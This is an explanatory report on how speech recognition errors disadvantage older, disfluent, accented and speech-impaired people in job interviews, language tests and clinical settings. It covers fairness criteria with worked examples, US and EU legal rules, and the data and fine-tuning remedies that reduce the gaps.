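Time limits could also put disfluent applicants at a disadvantage, even with a perfect transcript. Koenecke and colleagues found that silence made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% of the audio from others. At those rates, a two-minute limit per answer would leave about 71 seconds of speech for an applicant with aphasia and 102 seconds for one without.

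### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The applicant in the ACLU's complaint, D.K., is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons when she applied in spring 2024 to become a seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. She requested human captioning to follow the spoken questions, and Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles. She found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. She later received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

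The complaint argues that the recogniser probably mistranscribed her answers and that this lowered her score. It cites a study in which several recognisers did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting about half their words wrong. But it includes neither her transcript nor her score, so the harm in her own interview is only alleged.

HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment from HireVue. Intuit told the same publication that the allegations had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, there was no automatic score for recognition errors to lower. D.K. believed that software had written her feedback, based on the email's return address and generic wording, which seem to me weak evidence. Her complaint about the missing subtitles doesn't depend on who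 or what scored her.

The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. As of November 2025, Public Justice, which represents her, listed no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

An earlier episode in the complaint shows more clearly how recognition errors can change a score. When D.K. answered customers' calls, Intuit's software measured how closely she followed her scripts. She scored poorly on this one measure, and after a meeting with her manager she learned that the software was misrecognising her words and reporting departures from the script that she hadn't made. If a recogniser gets half of a worker's words wrong, a perfect reading of a 200-word script will appear to include only about 100 of the words. With a WER of 5%, it would appear to include about 190. According to the complaint,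 Intuit didn't correct the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

This account is also D.K.'s side of a dispute, and her case is about deafness and race. It applies to older and disfluent people only by analogy, in that any group with a high WER could lose points in the same way.

The ACLU has since raised similar concerns about another company, Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. In October 2026, it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company (ACLU, 2026). Most of the complaint concerns a test of emotional intelligence, but it also covers AI video interviews, which the ACLU says can perform worse for disabled applicants and people with accents.

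### Different scores for the same words

Accurate transcripts wouldn't guarantee equal scores. If two applicants read out the same script in different accents and a model that analyses the recordings rates one of them lower, their wording can't explain the gap.

The size of such effects seems to depend on the task and the model. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the answers of audio-language models vary with the speaker's accent. On recordings of 24 non-native English speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate, the lowest of the five tasks. One model, DeSTA, had the highest bias on four of the five. The models ranked similarly on a second collection of accents, in which everyone reads the same paragraph (correlation 0.76), so the differences between the models are probably not specific to one set of speakers.

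These results matter most for tools that analyse the recording directly. A scoring model that receives only a transcript is affected by an accent only through any transcription errors it causes. An audio model might also respond to a hoarse or slow voice, but tests of accent don't show whether it does.

### Hesitation as evidence of low fluency

Tests of spoken English usually treat frequent hesitation as evidence of low fluency. Learners hesitate while they search for a word or plan a sentence, so their hesitations partly reflect how well they know the language. A recogniser that deletes hesitations can therefore raise a learner's score if the scoring program relies on the transcript. A program that measures pauses and speed from the recording would be less affected.

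*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* lists the TOEIC and the TOEFL among the tests that use speech recognition in their speaking sections. The study ran five recognisers on recordings of 22 learners from six first-language backgrounds, each telling a story about a man and a woman who mix up their suitcases. The recordings contained 157 filled pauses, 40 repetitions and 54 revisions. The table shows how much of these disfluencies each recogniser transcribed when it was set to keep hesitations, or prompted to in Whisper's case. The last column gives the average accuracy of the words within each revision.

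| System | Filled pauses | Repetitions | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 98.7% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Rev AI V2 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Speechmatics Ursa 2 | 84.1% | 65.0% | 77.4% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 71.3% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.8% | 62.5% | 80.5% |

A learner's apparent fluency would depend on which system the test used and how the learner hesitates. AssemblyAI's system would make someone who repeats words look much more fluent than they sounded, but someone who says "um" a lot would still look hesitant. Whisper would instead favor the person who says "um".

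The figures for filled pauses can also make the systems look more accurate than they are. They divide the number of fillers in the transcripts by the number people actually said, so an invented filler can offset a missed one. In some recordings, the best two systems wrote up to 2.5 times as many fillers as the learner said. These errors can cancel out across 22 people and still give an individual the wrong score.

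Some sounds are ambiguous even to a careful human listener. A learner's weak vowel before "suitcase" might be "a" or "uh", and the study left such cases as the original transcribers had written them. The choice could affect a test result in two ways, because if the recogniser writes "uh", the learner seems both to have hesitated and to have left out an article.

The number of filled pauses Whisper transcribed depended heavily on its settings. Without a prompt, it transcribed only about 4 of the 157 (2.5%). A program that counted filled pauses in those transcripts would have rated nearly all the learners as equally fluent, although their actual counts ranged from 0 to 22.

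Whisper has no setting for keeping fillers, so the study gave it short prompts that included "um" and "uh". Several prompts made it invent text. One learner's transcript gained the clause "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase", which would have given the learner credit for grammar they hadn't produced. The best prompt combined the two fillers with four words from the story. A test-maker could write a similar prompt for a picture or a set story, but not so easily for an open question.

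The study evaluated transcripts, not test scores, and compared learners by first language and gender but not by age. Any effect on older test-takers is therefore an inference. The effect is probably small for healthy older people, who hesitate only slightly more than younger adults.

### A speech disorder in a fluency test

The consequences are more serious for someone who stutters. Suppose a woman speaks excellent English as a second language and stutters in both languages. A verbatim transcript of her answer might contain "the the the", which learners also say while searching for the next word. The two look the same in the text, so the scoring program may treat her stutter as poor English.

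Removing repetitions from the transcript would reduce the penalty for a candidate who stutters, but it would also stop the test from counting repetitions by learners who are struggling with the language. The candidate could still lose marks for vocabulary and grammar, because recognisers often transcribe repeated syllables as wrong words. A human examiner who knows about the stutter can allow for it, while a program needs either separate information about the speaker or a way to detect stuttering in the audio.

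Recognition errors can also lower scores on tasks that involve no free speech. In an elicited imitation test, the learner hears a sentence and repeats it, and a program can use a recogniser to check the words. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* didn't run such a test, but it did have the five systems transcribe short read sentences made of common words. They got 0.7% of the words wrong for American speakers, about 3% for Hindi speakers and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers. (The study used the match error rate, which is like WER but can't exceed 100%.)

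Each language had only four speakers, so these figures are poor estimates for Hindi or Vietnamese speakers in general. The errors may also partly reflect unclear pronunciation, which would be a fair reason to lose marks in a pronunciation test but not in a test of memory for grammar. In the memory test, a learner who repeated every word correctly could lose one mark in seven because the recogniser mistranscribed their accented speech.

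### Psychiatric interviews

Clinical records can preserve what a patient said, and in psychiatry how they said it may matter too. In *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, Hwang, Jordan and colleagues compared Whisper's transcripts of psychiatric interviews with careful verbatim ones. The 59 patients spoke French and were being assessed for their risk of psychosis, in interviews that lasted 49 minutes on average.

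The WER was 38% on the raw text and 25% after the researchers standardised punctuation, capitals and spelling variants. If patient and psychiatrist together speak 150 words a minute, a 49-minute interview contains about 7,350 words, and a WER of 25% means roughly 1,800 errors.

Many of these errors were omitted fillers such as "euh", the French "uh". When the researchers filtered such words out of both texts, the word error rate fell 8 points to 17%, and they attribute the whole drop to omitted fillers. Fillers may account for less of it, because the filtering also removed common function words and single letters.

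The 11 words that Hwang and colleagues treated as fillers also include "oui", "non" and "ok". Often these only show that someone is listening. But if a psychiatrist asks whether a patient hears voices, "non" may be the whole answer, and losing it matters much more than losing "euh". The researchers counted errors over the whole conversation without separating the two speakers, so some of the missing words were the psychiatrists'. The study therefore shows that hesitations disappear from these records, but it doesn't show how many of the patients' own hesitations are lost.

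The word error rate did not differ significantly among the 41 patients at risk of psychosis, the 11 not at risk and the 7 who had already had a first episode. Two of those groups are too small to rule out a difference. The researchers did not compare patients by age or test whether the errors would have changed a diagnosis.

An average WER can also hide a higher error rate in the most important passages. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Miner and colleagues in which the WER for psychotherapy sessions was 25% overall but 34% on passages about harm, such as self-harm or violence.

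### AI note-taking in clinics

AI scribes record ordinary medical appointments, transcribe them with speech recognition and use a language model to draft a clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check. Hospitals can adopt these tools quickly. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave one to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025.

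Leaving "um" out of an ordinary clinical note is usually harmless, but losing the "not" in "I'm not taking the blue tablets any more" could leave a drug the patient has stopped taking on their medication list. The language model that writes the note can repair some errors from context, but it can also turn a garbled sentence into a definite statement that looks correct.

RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from software, scored the human notes higher in every case. The study doesn't separate recognition errors from mistakes in summarising, and five visits are too few to show whether the AI notes are worse for older patients.

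Human review is the usual safeguard. In July 2026, the University of Cincinnati's *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* announced research showing "the importance of human review". The research is Elsayed's *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026), a review of literature from 2015 to 2025 with no new measurements. The risks Elsayed identifies include worse recognition of accents and speech disorders, noisy clinics, and clinicians who trust the software too much. Elsayed argues that a tired clinician can skim a draft that looks good enough and let an error into the record, where later notes copy it. That sequence is plausible, but Elsayed doesn't measure how often it happens or how many errors a careful review would catch.

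How much a clinician should check is also unsettled. In the university's announcement, Elsayed says someone needs to check the entire text. The paper suggests that each clinic set a minimum, such as the medication list, the diagnosed problems, the plan and important negative answers. Checking everything would catch more errors but could use up much of the time the software saves. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports only modest savings across five US hospitals.

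Omissions are probably the hardest errors to find, because a note with a missing symptom can still read well. The clinician could compare the note with the recording, but Elsayed also recommends keeping as little raw audio as possible to protect patients' privacy. Without the audio, the clinician and the patient have to check the note from memory.

Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, has warned that AI scribes get drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that it is often patients who notice (Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*). The UK medicines regulator has decided not to class the tools as medical devices, so according to Healthwatch no national body will check that they are safe and effective.

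Guillaud also cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who says errors are more likely when several people take part in the consultation or when the patient has a complex medical history or speaks little English. Older patients are more likely than younger ones to have a long history and to bring a relative, so their notes may well contain more errors even if the recogniser transcribes their speech just as accurately. A patient with dementia or aphasia may also be less able to spot a mistake and have it corrected.

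## When unequal recognition becomes unequal treatment

Most research on bias in speech recognition compares error rates. A patient or job applicant usually cares more about the result than the transcript, and a group with more recognition errors doesn't always get worse results. Whether a tool counts as fair depends on which of these standards it has to meet:

- Equal WER means that the recogniser has the same word error rate in every group.
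- Equalised odds means that the tool has the same sensitivity in every group, and also the same specificity.
- Calibration means that a score stands for the same risk in every group. If the tool gives 100 people a 30% risk of dementia, about 30 of them have it, whatever their age.

According to Patel and colleagues, speech recognition studies usually use equal WER as an implicit standard of fairness. Herron and colleagues count a recogniser as fair if any differences between groups are statistically negligible. A recogniser can pass that test because the study has too few speakers to detect a gap.

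Choosing a recogniser for equal WER across groups can also favour one that is worse for everyone. Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser with and without extra, altered copies of its training recordings. When people talked to a machine, the extra training cut the WER from 38.6% to 26.4% for teenagers and from 40.9% to 37.2% for people aged 65 and over, but the gap between the groups grew from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. The second recogniser is better for an older man who dictates reminders, but it may leave him worse off if he is competing with younger people for a job and the employer scores the transcripts.

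### Which words go missing

Two groups can have the same word error rate and get very different results. Suppose two people take a memory test and both answer "um a lamp and er a boat and a key". The recogniser drops two of the ten words from each answer.

| Words dropped | WER | Correct words counted |
|---|---|---|
| "um", "er" | 20% | 3 of 3 |
| "lamp", "boat" | 20% | 1 of 3 |

If the recogniser had the same word error rate (WER) for two groups but tended to drop hesitations in one and nouns in the other, an audit of WER would find no bias. Yet on a test that scores content, the second group would lose most of its score. On a test of fluency, the missing hesitations would matter more.

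A gap in WER can also be harmless. If a recogniser's only error is dropping every "um" and "er", people who hesitate twice as often have twice the WER, but a program that counts recalled words still scores everyone correctly. In the study that used Google's recogniser, patients had a higher WER than healthy people when reading aloud, but correcting the transcripts made no real difference to the classifiers.

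### A hypothetical screening programme

In a hypothetical example, a clinic screens two groups of 1,000 people, and 10% of each group have dementia. The tool has a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 80.8% for group A, but only 76.0% and 74.4% for group B. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the first pair of rates with manual transcripts and the second with automatic ones, so the example treats group A's transcripts as perfect and group B's as the output of an old recogniser.

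| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia whom the tool flags | 79 | 76 |
| People with dementia whom it misses | 21 | 24 |
| Healthy people whom it flags | 173 | 230 |
| Healthy people whom it clears | 727 | 670 |
| Chance that a flagged person has dementia | 31% | 25% |

Before rounding, group B has about 58 more false alarms and 3 more missed cases. Most of the extra errors affect healthy people, partly because specificity falls more than sensitivity and partly because healthy people make up 90% of those screened.

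The tool fails the standard of equalised odds. It also fails calibration, because people it flags have a 31% chance of dementia in group A and a 25% chance in group B. A doctor who knew only the combined figure of 28% would slightly overestimate the risk for everyone flagged in group B.

### Why the standards conflict

Both groups in that example had the same rate of dementia, so a tool that was equally accurate for each would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. But dementia becomes more common with age, and when the groups' rates differ, a tool that makes errors generally can't satisfy both standards.

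Suppose a tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at every age, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 50 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 240 |
| Healthy people flagged | 190 | 140 |
| Chance that a flagged person has dementia | 17% | 63% |

The tool satisfies equalised odds, but the same positive result means something very different in each group. In general, with p for the share of the group that has dementia,

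chance that a flagged person has dementia = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same and p rises, the result has to rise too.

The developer could instead adjust the tool so that a positive result means a 50% chance of dementia in both groups. With sensitivity still at 80%, each group would then have as many false alarms as correct detections. There would be 40 false alarms among the 950 healthy younger people (4%) and 240 among the 700 healthy older people (34%). A healthy older person would be about eight times as likely as a healthy younger one to get a false alarm.

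A clinic can avoid part of the conflict by keeping the original tool and interpreting its results by age. It would tell a younger person with a positive result that the risk is 17%, and an older person that it is 63%. Both statements are accurate, and the tool's error rates remain equal.

The same conflict arises when the clinic decides whom to refer to a specialist. If it refers everyone with a risk above 50%, it will refer 80% of the older people with dementia and none of the younger people with dementia. If it instead refers everyone the tool flags, more than four in five of the younger people it refers will be healthy.

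Unequal false alarm rates don't by themselves prove that the recogniser is at fault. They can also come from a decision to make scores mean the same thing at every age. More accurate recognition would reduce the number of people affected by that decision.

### Comparing people by age or by health

When an illness that affects speech is more common in one group, its effect on recognition can look like a difference between groups. Herron and colleagues imagine a set of recordings in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. The recogniser would seem worse for men even if it worked equally well for healthy men and women. They propose matching the groups on other characteristics, as they did with the Fair-speech recordings.

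The same thing can happen with age and dementia. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for healthy people and 30% for people with dementia, regardless of age. If 5% of a younger group and 30% of an older group have dementia, the average WER is 11% for the younger group and 16% for the older one. Matching the age groups on dementia status would remove the gap.

Matching can also hide a real problem. If a pharmacy's automated phone line fails callers with dementia, it will fail a larger share of older callers than younger ones, and a comparison restricted to healthy people wouldn't show this.

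Equalised odds accounts for whether people have dementia, since it compares people with dementia only with each other and healthy people only with each other, but it doesn't account for severity. If the older patients have more advanced dementia, it may be easier to detect, which could hide the effect of poorer speech recognition on sensitivity.

### When age norms correct a score and when they hide a fault

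Comparing a memory score with norms for the person's age can cancel out a recognition error that affects everyone of that age equally, provided the same recogniser scored the norm group.

Suppose people in their eighties recall 10 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the clinic classes a z-score of −1.5 or lower as below average. A woman who recalls 5 words has a z-score of (5 − 10) / 3 = −1.67, so she is classed as below average. If the recogniser misses exactly 2 words for everyone her age, her score falls to 3 and the norm to 8, so her z-score is still −1.67.

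Now suppose the recogniser misses 4 words for half of the people in their eighties and none for the rest. The average is again 8, but if the errors are unrelated to memory, the standard deviation rises to about 3.6. If the recogniser recognises all 5 of the woman's words, her z-score is (5 − 8) / 3.6, or about −0.8, and the clinic considers her memory normal. If a man recalls 6 words but the recogniser misses 4 of them, his z-score is (2 − 8) / 3.6, or about −1.7, and the clinic classes him as below average even though he remembered more words than she did.

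In both cases the average person in their eighties has a z-score of zero, so checking average scores by age would show nothing wrong. The clinic would have to compare automatic and human scores for individual people. The Dutch memory app's errors were uneven in this way.

### Is a flawed tool better than no tool?

Defenders of an unequal tool can argue that the alternative is often no screening. In the hypothetical programme, the tool still finds 76 of the 100 people with dementia in group B. If nobody would otherwise have tested them, withdrawing the tool because it finds 79 in group A would remove the gap without helping anyone.

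The argument depends on how the benefit of finding a case compares with the harm of a false alarm. The tool causes 2.2 false alarms for each case it finds in group A and 3.0 in group B.

- If finding a case is worth more than 3.0 false alarms, both groups gain from screening, although group B gains less.
- If it is worth between 2.2 and 3.0, group A gains and group B is worse off than with no screening.
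- If it is worth less than 2.2, the clinic shouldn't use the tool on either group.

The true value depends on what a diagnosis leads to. A false alarm that a nurse can rule out in ten minutes does much less harm than one that leads to months of worry and a brain scan.

The fair comparison is with whatever test the patient would otherwise get, and many clinics have other options. If the software replaces a clinician who scored both groups accurately, group B is worse off, even though the tool is better than no test. Existing tests can also have gaps, as the MoCA results of ethnic-minority participants in the CognoSpeak study suggest. Even if a tool beats every alternative, its developer has little excuse for leaving a gap that would be easy to close.

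The argument is much weaker for job interviews. Employers can interview people without the software, and an applicant who loses points because of a recognition error may lose the job to someone else. The software's benefit to the employer doesn't compensate that applicant.

### US rules for health care

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. As of July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation implementing it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), forbade health providers to discriminate through the use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decision-making. A dementia classifier that informs a diagnosis clearly qualifies,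 but it is less clear whether an AI scribe that only drafts notes does.

Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure age, disability or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A memory test with age norms uses age as an input, so the provider has to examine it. A classifier that receives only a transcript may produce more false alarms for older people because of recognition errors, even though age is not an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that classifier, but on a plain reading the duty to identify and reduce risk may not.

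People who stutter or have aphasia have further protections if their condition legally counts as a disability. Providers must communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others. They must also make reasonable changes to their procedures where necessary to avoid discrimination, unless a change would fundamentally alter their programme. For example, a clinic might have a clinician score the memory test of a man whose stutter causes recognition errors.

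In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

In July 2026, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. But recognition errors are rarely intentional, so patients whose foreign accents cause these errors will now find it harder to get help from HHS under Title VI. The change doesn't directly affect claims about age or disability, which Title VI doesn't cover.

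Providers also need to know how a tool performs for different groups. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a 2023 federal rule that required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, including how they had tested it for fairness. ONC, the health technology office at HHS, later proposed removing these "model card" requirements completely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) reports that the final rule, issued in October 2026, kept most of the proposal's core objectives but was much less sweeping. Clinics should check the final text before they count on getting these disclosures.

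### US rules for hiring

The health regulation doesn't apply to employment practices, so job applicants depend on other laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act is the most relevant to people with speech disorders. It requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested rather than an applicant's impaired speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure speaking. An interview score that falls because a recogniser mistranscribed stuttered speech is close to what this provision describes.

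Older applicants have weaker protection against unintended effects. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that it allows disparate-impact claims. However, two federal appeals courts ruled in 2016 and 2019 that job applicants cannot bring these claims.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth, the agency told its offices to close investigations of disparate-impact charges by 30 September 2025. People whose charges rested only on disparate impact received a letter allowing them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon driver whose charge included an age claim, sued the EEOC over the closure.

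An applicant who suspects a recognition error will find it difficult to go to court alone, because they usually can't see the transcript or score and have no way to compare them with other people's. Even the ACLU's complaint on behalf of D.K. included neither.

The EEOC has also taken its guidance on AI hiring tools off its website, according to the National Law Review, and the law firm Ogletree reports that the agency plans to rescind its guidelines on selection tests. The removed guidance explained Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers national origin but not age or disability. Title VII has not changed, so an applicant whose foreign accent led to a low score can still sue under it.

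### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but as of December 2026 those requirements don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards developers need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Likely speech-based examples | Rules apply from |
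|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Scoring of job interviews and some language tests | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | Dementia screening tools that need outside approval as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists employment and education among the Annex III uses. Until December 2027, applicants can rely on the EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment. It bans age and disability discrimination in hiring, including neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason.

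Once the high-risk rules apply, developers will have to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them. The Act doesn't specify whether an unbiased tool is one with equal WER, equalised odds or calibration. A developer could therefore report whichever criterion its tool meets, unless the technical standards specify one.

EU privacy law restricts the use of health data, which would include a record that someone stutters or has dementia. The amended Act already allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Hospitals and employers that use high-risk tools may also use health data for this purpose, but this permission doesn't require them to. Privacy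 law doesn't give age the same special protection, so developers can compare error rates by age without this exemption.

Tools already on the market when the rules take effect in December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Replacing an interview tool's recogniser might count as a significant change, which could discourage the company selling it from switching to a more accurate one. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

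## What reduces the errors, and at what cost

Developers usually judge a new recogniser by its average error rate, which can fall while some speakers gain very little. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for people with dysarthria, which is slurred or slow speech caused by muscle weakness, and to a fifth for people without it. If the two rates had started at 50% and 10%, they would have ended at about 17% and 2%. The gap would have shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 15, but the error rate for people with dysarthria would have risen from five times that of other speakers to about eight times. For a memory test, the gap in points matters more than the ratio, because each point means one more wrong word in every hundred.

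### Altered copies of the training recordings

The cheapest way to get more varied training data is to alter recordings the developer already has. Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser on about 430 hours of speech from adults aged 18 to 65, then trained it again with added copies of the recordings at 90% and 110% of normal speed. They also used spectral augmentation, which hides random blocks of time or frequency so that the network can't depend on any single cue. The table gives the WER before and after these changes.

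| Speakers | Reading, before | Reading, after | Talking, before | Talking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–65 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 23.7% | 19.9% |
| Teenagers | 21.5% | 18.4% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 27.7% | 25.7% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Gap, older people and teenagers | 6.2 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Gap, older people and ages 18–65 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 17.3 |

Older people got better transcripts in both settings, but they gained less than either of the other groups. The gap between them and teenagers, the best-recognised group in the test collection, grew, while the gap between them and adults aged 18 to 65 hardly changed. The comparison with the 18-to-65 group is rough, because that group read broadcast news or talked on the telephone, while the other two talked to a machine. The 18-to-65 group's recordings also came from the same collection as the training data.

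The altered copies may suit young voices better, because playing a recording faster usually raises its pitch. Children's WER on reading fell from 41.6% to 35.0%, while non-native adults' did not improve (57.2% before, 57.5% after). The method needs only computing time, not new recordings, so it is worth using, but it didn't close the age gap.

Whether a remedy closes a gap can also depend on the comparison group. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the same 430 hours, the gap in error rates between older people and teenagers talking to a machine narrowed from 10.3 to 6.3 points. But the error rate for adults aged 18 to 65 on telephone calls fell from 54.1% to 22.7%. Before fine-tuning, that rate was slightly higher than the rate for older people talking to a machine, and afterwards it was 21 points lower. Much of that change probably comes from Whisper learning the collection's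 recording conditions and transcription habits.

### Recordings from the speakers who are missing

The Speech Accessibility Project collects North American English from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's*, a 2024 paper on an early release of the data, showed that training on some speakers with Parkinson's lowered the WER for others. For the project's 2025 challenge, 22 teams built recognisers with about 334 hours of speech from 424 people. The recognisers were tested on 50 other people, who read or said sentences that were also not in the training data. The best team's recogniser had a WER of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for Whisper large-v2 without further training.

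Recognition improved more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's, even though people with Parkinson's had supplied 73% of the training speech. The average WER of the five best systems fell from a baseline of 16.9% to 7.4% for people with ALS, and from 17.1% to 10.1% for people with Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ALS speakers in the test may have varied less, and with 50 test speakers in all, a few unusual voices could produce a gap of almost 3 points.

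*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026), an entry to the project's second challenge, gives better evidence that new data can narrow a gap. The team fine-tuned NVIDIA's Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people, then sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. The table gives the character error rate (CER) on sentences that were not in the training data.

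| Whisper's CER for the speaker | People | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people who were hardest to recognise gained most by either measure, and the gap between the top and bottom rows fell from about 50 points to 29. The recogniser still got nearly a third of their characters wrong. Everyone in the test had a speech impairment, so it did not measure the remaining gap between them and people without one.

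Fine-tuned systems look better than they are when they are tested on sentences from their training data. For new speakers, the fine-tuned model's CER was 2.6% on sentences from its training data and 6.4% on new ones. The training sentences weren't easier, since the original Parakeet did worse on them than on the new ones. A tool could benefit from this effect if it uses a fixed reading passage, but not if it asks for a free description. Training heavily on a memory test's word list may also be risky, because the recogniser might write the correct word when a patient says something close to it.

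SeniorTalk, a collection of Chinese conversations between people aged 75 to 85, was expensive to make for its size. Chen and colleagues paid each of the 202 participants 330 to 400 yuan and needed 14 trained annotators to label 55.5 hours of speech. Fine-tuning on it cut the CER of the largest Whisper model from 57.7% to 23.8%, and of the smallest from 92.2% to 58.8%. It barely helped Paraformer, whose CER fell from 14.9% to 14.4%. A developer would have gained more by switching from Whisper to Paraformer than by fine-tuning Whisper. Because SeniorTalk has no younger speakers, these figures don't show whether fine-tuning closed the gap between older and younger speakers.

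Collecting recordings of older people also creates a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues warn that criminals could use the recordings to clone older people's voices for telephone fraud, so the team gives access only to vetted academic researchers and forbids commercial use. As a result, a company that sells a screening tool can't train on the data.

Specialised training seems not to have helped in a small Dutch test by van Dijk and colleagues. The test included a version of Whisper that other researchers had fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers. With fillers, capitals and punctuation removed, its WER on conversations with a health chatbot was 14%. Five of the six general multilingual models had lower WERs, including Whisper large-v3 (6%), Mistral's Voxtral (9%) and the older Whisper large-v2 (10%).

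The conversations came from only ten people, and the reference transcripts favour large-v3. On 200 sentences read aloud, where the written text can serve as the reference, the fine-tuned model still had a higher WER than large-v3 (7% against 3%). But general models also make mistakes. When one person answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), large-v2 wrote the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time".

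These results are compatible if fine-tuning helps most where a recogniser is doing badly. It helped Whisper a lot on very old Chinese speakers and Parakeet on severe speech impairments, but did little for Paraformer or for people with mild impairments. A sensible developer would test current general models first, then collect recordings from the speakers they fail on. Some of these models can run locally, which avoids sending patients' speech to another company. A shortened version of large-v3 had a WER of 8% in the Dutch test and took 1.4 seconds per clip on a laptop, compared with 3.4 seconds for the full model.

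### Training a recogniser to keep hesitations

A developer can often lower the reported WER by changing a setting that deletes hesitations. In tests of dictation software, *Beyond Word Error Rate* compared Google's Gemini with and without its clean-up setting. Clean-up lowered the WER from 6.9% to 3.9% when transcripts were scored against the script people were reading from, almost entirely by leaving out extra words. It raised the WER by 0.8 points when they were scored against what people actually said, a difference small enough to be chance.

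A recogniser has to be trained on transcripts that contain hesitations in order to keep them. For CrisperWhisper, Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on about 29,000 clips of meetings, 105,000 podcast clips built around an "uh" or "um", and ordinary read sentences. They gave each of the two fillers its own token. They also made the space between words a separate token, so that the network can assign a pause to the space instead of the next word. To discourage invented text, they paired recordings of pure noise with empty transcripts in 1% of the training samples.

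On verbatim transcripts of meetings, CrisperWhisper lowered the WER from ordinary Whisper's 16.8% to 9.7%. On audiobooks, the two were within one percentage point of each other. By the paper's count, omitted words on the meetings fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, so all other errors together must have risen from about 5% to 7.5%. Some of these may be broken-off words that ordinary Whisper omits and CrisperWhisper transcribes incorrectly. The training and test meetings came from the same collection, which probably made the results better than they would be on other recordings.

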